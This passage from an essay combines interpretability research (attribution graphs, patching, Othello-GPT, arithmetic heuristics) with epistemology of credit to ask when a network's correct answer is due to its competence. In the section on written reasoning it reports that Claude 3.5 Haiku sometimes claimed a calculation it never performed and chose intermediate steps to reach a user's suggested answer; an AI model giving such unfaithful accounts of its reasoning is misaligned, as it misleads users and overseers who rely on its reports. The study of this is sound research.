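Such a skill can be a competence even if its failures form no pattern, because a competence needs only a stated range and a sufficient success rate. But without a pattern, we can't extend the claim beyond the tests. We know roughly where someone who adds column by column will fail: on long sums, or when tired. The model fails wherever its rules give the right answer too little support, and we can't predict where that will be from how addition works. Success with numbers up to 300 is therefore a much weaker reason to expect success up to 900 than it would be if the model followed a known procedure. Accuracy can also vary within the tested range. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models were less accurate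 with larger numbers.

Another objection, that nothing in a set of heuristics represents addition as such, would also apply to a mechanical adding machine. No gear in it represents addition, yet the machine is good at adding because its parts move in a way that depends on the sum. The objection is also weaker than it appears for Llama-3.1-8B, because the model forms the sum 14 whether the question is about numbers or months, and later layers can turn it into either "14" or "February".

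The objection is stronger against the claim that a model *understands* addition. Beckmann and Queloz use the term "principled understanding" only for cases where a compact circuit connects facts the model would otherwise have to memorize. A few thousand neurons with overlapping rules are not obviously compact. Beckmann and Queloz also expect such circuits to coexist with heuristics in the same model, so they would ask which mechanism handles a particular task.

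Finding heuristics inside a model doesn't show whether the model is competent. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of heuristics in Pythia-6.9B, which got only 4% of subtractions right on the prompts where Llama3-8B got 96%. If both models subtract by heuristics, only Llama3-8B has a set good enough to count as a competence.

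## Finding which mechanism produced a particular answer

A model can be competent at subtraction and still get a particular answer some other way. Llama3-8B subtracts mostly by combining partial rules, but its training text probably contains "100 − 50 = 50" many times, so it may recall that answer.

Finding which mechanism produced a particular answer requires tracing how the model produced that answer, because averages over many prompts can hide differences between answers. If a model recalls half of its answers and computes the other half, recall and computation contribute equally on average, even though each answer came from only one of them.

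### Tracing one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" to the earlier question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The first step in finding the mechanism that produced this answer is to choose a contrasting prompt, such as the same question with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Only the city differs, so any difference in the model's activations must come from the city.

The choice of contrast determines which components a researcher can find. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". Changing only the second B to a new letter breaks the link between the premises, which helps locate the components that use the link. Changing all the letters keeps the link and helps locate the components that carry particular letters to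 the end of the prompt.

The second step is activation patching between the two runs, which shows where the relevant information is but not how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

For this, researchers can build an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others on a single prompt. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a *replacement model*, which imitates the MLP layers using features that often have a recognizable meaning. For each prompt, they add corrections wherever the imitation differs from the original, and they keep the original model's attention fixed. The strength of each link in the graph is then

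contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. For example, if the Texas features have an activation of 5 and a connection of weight 0.4 to a feature that promotes "Austin", they contribute 2 to it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. A program removes the less important features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of what the graph explains. Researchers then manually group features with similar meanings.

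*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the Dallas prompt. In this graph, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test the graph by intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they saw the results, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model output something that wasn't a capital. The swap that produced "Sacramento", described earlier, was another test of this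 kind, using California features taken from the Oakland prompt.

This example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A tester who traces an answer will therefore probably not find a clear explanation.

### When two routes lead to the same answer

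Suppose a model both recalls the answer to a sum and computes it. Recall adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, computation adds 3, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 2. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes recall, computation, or both.

| Routes left working | Logit of the right answer | Logit of the best wrong answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and computation | 7 | 2 | Right |
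| Recall only | 4 | 2 | Right |
| Computation only | 3 | 2 | Right |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | Wrong |

When recall and computation can each produce the correct answer on their own, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. A standard example is a window hit by two stones at once, each hard enough to break it. If a cause had to be something the result would not have happened without, neither recall nor computation would be a cause of the correct answer, which is absurd because nothing else supports it.

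As the archer's two gusts showed, a success can depend on a competence without manifesting it. When a success is overdetermined, a competence can also produce it even though the success doesn't depend on that competence. So removing one component and checking whether the output changes can lead us to wrongly credit that component with the answer or wrongly rule it out.

Measuring logits as well as outputs helps. For example, if the right answer's logit leads by 5 with both routes intact, by 2 without computation, and by 1 without recall, then each route was contributing even though the output never changed. Removing routes in combination also helps, although the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,023 with ten routes.

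In this example, recall and computation were each enough for the right answer. If computation added only 1, it would still increase the lead, but only recall would be enough by itself. If each added 1.5, the right answer would require both.

A model may also have a backup route that activates only when the main one fails. Suppose recall normally suppresses computation, so computation adds nothing to the logit. If a researcher removes recall, computation starts and the answer stays correct. The result looks the same as in the table, but the original answer came from recall alone. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to measure what computation contributes while recall is still working.

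The Dallas prompt may be a case of overdetermination, because the direct links from Dallas to Austin could support the answer alongside the route through Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features can't separate the two routes, because both start there. Replacing the Texas features with California features is more informative, because it leaves the direct links in place. The answer changed, so those links were too weak to keep "Austin" ahead once the California features supported "Sacramento". But they might have been strong enough to produce "Austin" without a competing answer.

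### Logic against plausibility

Different mechanisms can also produce different answers. A *syllogism* is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." The argument is absurd but valid, provided that there are apples.

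In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models to judge whether such arguments were valid. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering immediately | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
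| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, it rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Its perfect score in the first row is therefore weak evidence of logical ability, because a model that accepted every argument with a plausible conclusion would get the same score.

Beckmann and Queloz attribute such errors to content-based mechanisms that outcompete a circuit for formal logic. They cite Kim and colleagues, who found such a circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) favour B, because the first premise says that all A are B. Another head suppresses B, which occurs in both premises, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. When the researchers disabled all the other heads, the model did as well as before on arguments written with letters.

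With false premises, such as "All people are blond", removing the circuit still hurt performance, but the circuit alone was no longer enough to restore it. Kim and colleagues suspect interference from heads that encode beliefs about the world. The result fits this explanation poorly, because silencing the other heads should have helped if they had mainly been pushing the model away from the right answer.

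Another test gives clearer evidence of interference. Changing the subject of an argument, such as "men" in "All men are humans", shouldn't affect how strongly the model prefers the right completion. The change made almost no difference when the terms were letters, but when they were words it reduced the right completion's lead by 0.66 on average, with wide variation. Both tests had the model complete arguments, which is a different task from judging whether they are valid.

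The work on judging validity suggests a somewhat different explanation. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid". They did the same for "false" and "true" judgments about single statements. The two differences were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding the true-false difference to the model's activations could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid". The model may therefore be confusing two similar signals, rather than running two separate circuits, one stronger than the other. The differences for two other yes-or-no judgments were much less similar to the one for validity, so the similarity doesn't come just from the format of the answers.

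On either explanation, the model seems to have some competence with logical form. Valentino and colleagues added the same set of numbers to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on every argument. Its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 85.1%, and their measure of how much content influenced its answers fell by more than half. Because the added numbers were the same for every argument, they couldn't indicate which arguments were valid, so the model must already have had some information about that.

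To find out whether a network used logic to judge an argument correctly, a tester can keep the argument's form and replace its words with ones that make the conclusion absurd. If the network's judgment changes, the plausibility of the original conclusion probably contributed to its first answer.

### A board and some shortcuts

Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, may use different mechanisms at different stages of the same game. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations*, the 2022 paper that introduced the network, reports that it developed an internal representation of the board, although it was trained only on lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board.

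In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the state of each square from the activations. The probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy once the researchers described discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

They then edited the representation so that a disc changed colour. The network's top predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors compared with the legal moves on the edited board, down from 2.72 without the edit. The network therefore uses the board it represents to predict moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models trained on Othello also learned the board's layout.

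From about move 30, roughly halfway through the game, the network seems to find legal moves differently. It often has all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one in which it has the board right. This held even when the researchers counted only the squares that make each move legal. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Beckmann and Queloz describe later work that found such rules, including "clock neurons" that track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common near the end, such as those on the edge.

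After move 30, editing the network's board representation still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. This shows that the representation can override the simpler rules, but not that the network needed it to produce the unedited answer. The rules may produce a first answer that the representation then corrects, or both may support the same moves throughout, so a legal move late in the game could come from either or both.

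Edits also worked only if the researchers changed enough layers, possibly because later layers can still use information from the unedited ones. Another possible reason is the *Hydra effect*, in which a network repairs its computation after an intervention, as with the backup route.

### A mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models are a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and range from memorized text to general algorithms. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they investigated, including the two routes by which the model added 36 and 59 and the two by which it identified Michael Jordan's sport.

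One objection is that people also use shortcuts and parallel processes. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases. The syllogism results suggest that this is a difference of degree. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 61% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions without written reasoning and 93% with it, so it can at least partly override its bias toward plausible conclusions.

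A mixture of mechanisms can also be reliable. The five frequencies in the modular addition network also work in parallel, and together they give the right answer to every sum. But a tester can't tell from a model's success which mechanisms produced it, so a model may do well on one test using mechanisms that will fail on the next.

### What a trace can miss

An attribution graph can omit the step that a tester wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after the letter B in the question, but it didn't show how the model had picked 1945. The model made that choice through attention, which the method holds fixed and therefore can't explain. A tester couldn't use this graph to tell whether the model knew the date or guessed correctly.

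The replacement model is also an imperfect imitation. Ameisen and colleagues' best version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy ones. The corrections added for each prompt make the outputs match exactly, but they don't ensure that both models reach those outputs by the same steps. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. The corrections also have no interpretation. In the graph for one request with scrambled spelling, they made up nearly everything at the positions of the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

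Interventions can mislead too. In some of Anthropic's experiments, the method guarantees that suppressing one feature will affect certain others exactly as the graph predicts, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Even a change in the output can mislead if the intervention is unnatural. The researchers often pushed features well below zero instead of switching them off, and swapping in a place that isn't a US state sometimes took a stronger push than swapping in California. Suppose a component is normally inactive during addition, but forcing it to an extreme value changes the answer from 14 to 13. The component can affect the answer, but it had no part in producing the original one. Checking how active it was in the undisturbed run helps avoid crediting it with that answer.

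Several circuits may also fit the same behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers shouldn't assume a network has a single correct division into parts, because different divisions suit different purposes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues studied twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher could count several mechanisms for producing that word, or group the features and count one.

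Two descriptions of the same mechanism can both be correct if they differ only in how much detail they include. But if two proposed circuits predict different results from the same intervention, at least one is wrong, and the researcher can test them by running the intervention. To tell whether the network recalled or computed the answer, the researcher needs a more specific description than "produces the sum", which could cover both.

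### Written reasoning

The steps a model writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer, though reading them is much easier than tracing its activations. Anthropic compared two calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, its activations contained features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

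When a user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate values that would lead to it. If the suggestion is right, the model gives a correct answer with plausible steps, even though the answer came from the user. A tester can check for this by suggesting a different answer. If an intermediate value changes to fit the new suggestion, the model didn't get that value from the problem.

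Written reasoning can still contribute to an answer, as the improvement on syllogisms suggests. A researcher can test whether a particular step mattered by changing it and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

### Tracing in 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand the circuits a model used on a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per prompt, tracing 100 answers would take 300 hours. Much of the research since then has aimed to reduce this labor.

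*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features in a graph, a task researchers had done by hand. It tests the method on one model and 15 graphs that people had already analysed. The method groups features without using their positions in the prompt or their influence on one another, both of which a human analyst would consider. *ADAG* (2026) also describes graphs automatically, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for building replacement models and graphs on a larger scale.

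Other projects apply tracing to new kinds of task. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to Gemma-3-4b, a Google model that accepts images as well as text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to try to infer whether code written by a model is correct, which would make tracing a way to check individual answers. It uses a model of about 2 billion weights and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, while programmers routinely give whole files of code to much larger models.

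Automatic labelling makes a graph quicker to read but can't restore what the graph leaves out. For the question about the Second World War, even perfect labels for every feature would not explain how the model produced the answer 1945.

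## Which evidence can support crediting the network

Even if a researcher traces an answer and finds that the network computed it instead of recalling it, someone could still refuse the network credit, because a competence can help produce a success without explaining much of it. Philosophers have argued about how much the competence must explain, mostly when discussing human knowledge. Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, holds that when we say someone knows something, we mean to give that person credit for getting it right. Such a theory has to explain when a person deserves credit for a success.

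In *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), Wayne Riggs distinguishes credit as praiseworthiness from credit as attributability. A teacher who gives an A to an essay by a gifted student who hardly worked is attributing the essay to the student's ability, not rewarding effort. Only attributability matters when we credit a network with a correct answer.

### Salience and manifestation

On Greco's early account, a person believes the truth because of her abilities if they are an important and necessary part of what caused the true belief and no other cause stands out more as the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of salience with a tiger that wanders into the lobby of an apartment building and makes the residents panic. The panic also depends on people's fear of tigers, but that fear is normal, so we name the tiger as the cause.

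By this standard, we don't credit the power supply for a network's correct answer, because computers normally have power. But what we credit can depend on what we want to know. A user who wants to know why a network got 158 for 226 − 68 may credit its ability to subtract, while an engineer who wants to know why it succeeded where another network of the same design failed may credit its training data.

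Greco later gave up this account. According to *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* (2023), it gave the wrong result when someone happens to look at the only real barn in an area full of fakes, and nobody could say how much salience is needed for knowledge.

Sosa explains credit through dispositions instead. A success is due to a competence when it manifests the competence, much as breaking manifests a glass's fragility. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, reports Sosa's distinction between explaining why a belief exists and why it is correct. For example, Anya has excellent evidence that her colleague Nogot owns a Ford, and infers that someone in her office owns one. Nogot faked the evidence, but another colleague, Havit, does own a Ford. Anya's reasoning explains why she has the belief but not why it is true. Similarly, a network's skill with the format of sums may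 explain why it outputs a number but not why the number is right.

Turri (2011), in *Manifest Failure*, argues that being correct because of a competence is not enough for knowledge. In his example, Watson competently inspects a murder scene and concludes that the murderer has a limp. The scene is misleading, and the murderer walks normally. Holmes doesn't want Watson to be discouraged when Watson is working so competently, so he finds the murderer and kicks him hard enough to give him a limp. Watson's belief is now true because he was competent, but he doesn't know that the murderer has a limp.

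Turri therefore requires the success to manifest the competence, and illustrates the difference with a microwave oven. Normally, its microwaves heat a cup of water until it boils. In a second case, they ignite a badly insulated wire, the fire shuts down the part that produces microwaves, and the flames spread and boil the water. The water boils because of the oven both times, but we say "the oven boiled the water" only in the normal case.

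Turri doesn't define "manifests". He relies on our ordinary understanding of the word, which is enough for microwaves because we know roughly how they heat water. We don't have a similar understanding of how a network's competence normally produces an answer. Researchers have to work that out before anyone can tell whether an answer reached by an unusual route manifests the competence.

### Directions from a stranger

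Lackey objects to credit theories with the example of Morris, who has just arrived at Chicago's train station. He asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower, and she happens to be a lifelong Chicago resident who gives him perfect directions. Lackey argues that Morris now knows where the tower is but doesn't deserve the credit, because the stranger's familiarity with the city explains why his belief is true.

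She compares him with Fiona, who sees the one real barn among the fakes and believes it is a barn. Fiona's eyesight explains her true belief much more than anything Morris did explains his, yet credit theorists typically deny her credit because she was lucky. A standard for credit strict enough to exclude lucky successes therefore also excludes Morris and much of what people learn by being told, while one loose enough to include Morris lets in the lucky successes as well.

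Greco replies that people can share credit. Turri gives the example of an ice hockey player who taps the puck into an empty net after a teammate's brilliant play and still gets credit for the goal. Greco also requires the hearer to reliably tell good sources of testimony from bad ones. Lackey answers that Morris would have trusted a competent-looking liar just as readily.

Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, like a quarterback whose touchdown pass also depends on his teammates. Lackey thinks Morris is more like a quarterback who has no idea whether his receiver is in a position to catch the ball. She adds that someone can also deserve partial credit for a lucky success. In her example, Isabella spends three days on a proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign on the first night and adds one elsewhere on the second. Isabella deserves part of the credit for reaching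 a true conclusion, but she was also lucky that the two changes cancelled out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Greco has since argued that a speaker and hearer can act jointly, so that the success belongs to them both. Riggs doubts that Morris even knows where the tower is.

Lackey's dilemma is a problem for the claim that *all* knowledge deserves credit, which someone testing a network doesn't have to make. A tester can agree that Morris knows where the tower is but deserves little credit for it. Isabella's proof is more relevant to networks, because it closely resembles the case in which one fault shifts 13 to 14 and another shifts it back. The network's procedure deserves some credit for that 13, but the answer isn't apt.

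### Whether credit requires a motive

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt several definitions of knowledge to language models. Their definition of virtue knowledge requires the model to be motivated only by truthfulness. They take this condition from Linda Zagzebski. As Brogaard explains, Zagzebski defines a virtue as a lasting excellence that includes a motivation towards some end and reliable success in achieving it. In an appendix, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues describe virtue in Sosa's terms, which require reliability rather than a motivation.

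A network that adds modulo 113 could meet one of these standards and fail the other. The simplest form of reliabilism requires only a true belief that comes from a reliable process, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*. The network's process is reliable, whether or not its outputs count as beliefs. But it is hard to see what it would mean for the network to be motivated by truthfulness. There is even some evidence against this motive in language models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose its intermediate values to reach an answer a user had suggested.

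Fierro and colleagues found inconsistencies between how research on language models treats knowledge and how epistemologists define it. They surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether language models can know anything. Such opinions help researchers choose a definition that others will recognize, but they can't establish whether credit requires a motive.

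Brogaard argues that even reliabilists need a motive for some kinds of knowledge. Sosa's "knowing full well", for example, requires a person to aim at judging competently and to assess her own chances of success. That may be right about people, but attributing a success to a performer's competence is a more modest claim. It can apply to things without motives, such as a microwave that boils water.

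Testers usually care about a network's answer because of what it indicates about later answers, so they have a reason to care whether the network is reliable. Zagzebski objects that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, but anyone who wants a second cup still has a reason to care about the machine.

### What each kind of evidence bears on

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Which program understands falling objects better depends partly on whether a test score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. A score is only evidence of general competence, because a claim of general competence covers cases outside the test.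 The look-up program, for instance, has no prediction for a time missing from its table.

Success on *unseen combinations* and longer problems is mainly evidence that the network has the competence. If the answer we want to judge was itself to an unseen problem, the network can't simply have retrieved a memorized answer. The success rate also helps show how much the competence explains the correct answer, provided the network used the competence to produce it. If a procedure is right on 99% of similar cases, luck plays little part in its successes.

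*Altered rules* help locate the limits of a competence and can also reveal what else contributes to a network's successes. GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences much more often than scrambled ones, so its familiarity with English partly explains its success on the ordinary ones.

A solution to a new problem can't be a stored answer, but one success among an unknown number of failures is weak evidence of reliability. Philosophers disagree about whether credit requires reliability. Sosa's definition of competence requires it, but Turri argues that no other kind of achievement does, and even the best baseball hitters fail most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes studies in which about 80% of people attributed knowledge to someone relying on sight or memory, whether that person was right 90% of the time or 10%.

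A tester who keeps Sosa's definition can still credit a rare discovery to a narrower, reliable competence. If a model seldom finds a promising idea but usually turns one into a proof, its competence at proving deserves credit for the proof, though luck played a larger part in finding the idea. If a checker first had to discard hundreds of failed attempts, it shares the credit for the result.

A *late jump in accuracy* adds the least, because it doesn't show how the finished network reached any particular answer.

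A *recovered algorithm* shows what a competence is based on and lets us predict where the competence will fail. It is also good evidence about a single answer if nothing else in the network could have produced that answer. We can seldom safely assume this of a language model, because it has many parallel mechanisms.

A *single-answer trace* is the most direct evidence of what produced an answer, but it is little evidence about other cases. It can also measure how much each route added to the right answer's logit, though these amounts are not shares of credit. If recall adds 4 and computation adds 3, it doesn't follow that recall deserves four-sevenths of the credit, and Greco's difficulty in quantifying salience is a reason to doubt that any formula could convert the amounts into shares. The amounts can show whether a route was active and whether it would have been enough by itself. If both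 routes were active and each was enough, the success manifests both, but a backup route that stayed inactive gets no credit.

| Evidence | Does the network have the competence? | Did the competence produce this answer? | Does it explain enough of the success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen combinations | Strong evidence, for the kinds of case tested | Rules out a stored answer if this problem was unseen | A high success rate leaves little to luck, if the competence was at work |
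| Altered rules | Strong evidence about its limits | Weak; typical errors suggest the usual procedure | Can reveal help from familiar wording or probable answers |
| New problems | Weak without a count of attempts | Rules out a stored answer, but not a lucky search | Depends on the number of attempts, the checker and any human steering |
| Late accuracy jump | Adds little to the held-out score | None | None |
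| Recovered algorithm | The strongest evidence | Strong if no other mechanism could have produced it | Strong if the algorithm accounts for nearly all of the output |
| Single-answer trace | Weak | The strongest evidence, if the trace includes the crucial step | Shows which routes were active and which were enough |

For a language model, a tester will therefore usually need evidence from at least two rows: a test over many cases to show that the model has the competence, and a trace to connect that competence to the answer.

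### Does a competence need a single mechanism?

Llama3-8B subtracts with thousands of neurons that implement partial rules. One could call this a single competence at subtraction, or many small competences that together look like one.

The best reason to require a single mechanism is that success is weaker evidence about untested cases when it comes from a collection of partial rules than when it comes from a known procedure. If we required no unity at all, we could also treat unrelated abilities, such as adding and naming capitals, as one competence and credit it with every success of either.

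We credit people with their successes without requiring that a single mechanism produce them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Greco's *Achieving Knowledge* explains his idea of ability through Derek Jeter, the baseball player on the book's cover. Jeter's skill is a disposition to hit the ball more often than most players under the right conditions. It surely draws on eyesight, timing and strength, but we credit him with a hit without asking how these fit together.

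Human reasoning also relies heavily on rules of thumb. The philosopher Mark Alfano cites evidence that these rules are unreliable to challenge the idea that most people have intellectual virtues. Abrol Fairweather and Carlos Montemayor reply that rules of thumb can be more reliable than the traditional patterns of inference, which people tend to misuse. Both sides are arguing about how often such rules give the right answer, so a collection of rules could satisfy both if it were reliable enough.

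The case against requiring a single mechanism is stronger than the case for it, but the parts still have to be related. A reasonable condition is that they contribute to the same choice of answer. The partial rules for subtraction meet this condition, because only their combination singles out 158. Adding and naming capitals fail it, since neither ability helps with the other's questions. Untested cases are still a problem, which is a reason to test every region of the range before claiming that the network is competent across all of it.

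### Does it have to reach beyond the trained domain?

The network that adds modulo 113 goes beyond its training examples but not its training domain, since it can't use any other modulus. Some people would therefore deny it credit for a general competence.

One reason not to credit the network is that engineers choose the domain. If a network succeeds exactly where they supplied plenty of examples and fails everywhere else, their choice of examples may seem to explain its successes better than anything the network does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zagzebski also prefers to define virtues broadly, for example as open-mindedness rather than open-mindedness towards friends while in a good mood. A competence at adding modulo 113 and no other number looks like one of these narrowly defined virtues.

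Every competence has limits. Jeter still deserves credit for a hit in baseball even if he can't play cricket. Sosa holds that a community's interests help determine what a competence has to cover. If he is right, competence with a single modulus can be enough, because the engineers may need nothing more.

Factual recall is an even better counterexample to the rule that competence must reach beyond the trained domain. A network can't recall a fact that was missing from both its training text and its prompt, so under that rule, a network would get no credit for any fact it recalled, however reliably it did so.

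It therefore makes more sense to limit the claimed competence to the range of cases the network handles than to require a wide range before giving it any credit. When a task follows a rule, a tester who wants evidence of a method can still require the network to succeed on cases within that range that weren't in its training data. The engineers' choice of examples can't fully explain those successes, because the network had to get from the examples to answers that nobody gave it.

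### Four answers

The answer 13 for 55 + 71 modulo 113 is the easiest of these to credit to the network. Researchers have recovered the network's algorithm, and it works for every pair of numbers. If neither 55 + 71 nor 71 + 55 was in the training set, the network had no stored answer. The algorithm also scores 13 well above every other number, so little depends on luck. The accounts of Sosa, Greco and Turri all support crediting the network with adding modulo 113. Under Fierro and colleagues' definition, however, the answer counts as virtue knowledge only if the network also had the required motive.

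When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =" with 158, the evidence for crediting it with a general competence is good but incomplete. The model got 96% of such subtractions right, and its partial rules work together closely enough to count as one competence. But the experiments that identified those rules averaged over many prompts, so only tracing how the model produced this particular answer could show that recall played no part. Until someone does that, we can provisionally credit the model with subtracting numbers of about this size without written steps.

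A network that names Canberra as Australia's capital is in a similar position to Morris. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models can meet a reliabilist standard but not a reflective one, and that they pass on information whose basis other people established. If the network also answers reworded questions correctly, it deserves credit for recalling the fact, but its sources deserve most of the credit for the answer being true.

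The network could deserve a larger share of the credit if it were a reliable receiver in Greco's sense. To test this, researchers could train it on invented facts from two sets of documents, one of which is usually wrong. They would include both versions of each disputed fact equally often, then ask the network about those facts. A network that mostly gave the reliable documents' version would be telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, which Morris didn't do.

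The weakest case is a base 9 sum. Suppose GPT-4, given no worked examples, correctly outputs 100 for 27 + 62. It got most such sums wrong under those conditions, so it lacked a competence on Sosa's definition. It can't simply have added in base 10, but it may have converted the numbers, added them directly in base 9, or guessed a round number. We could distinguish these only with a trace of its computation. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, it was far more accurate, so the case for crediting it with the same answer would be much stronger.

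A correct answer in base 9 can also come from the wrong competence. If a network adds 23 and 34 in base ten despite the instruction to use base 9, it outputs 57, which is right in both bases. The answer comes from a competence at adding in base ten, so a tester who marks it correct on a test of base 9 credits the network with an ability it didn't use and may not have.
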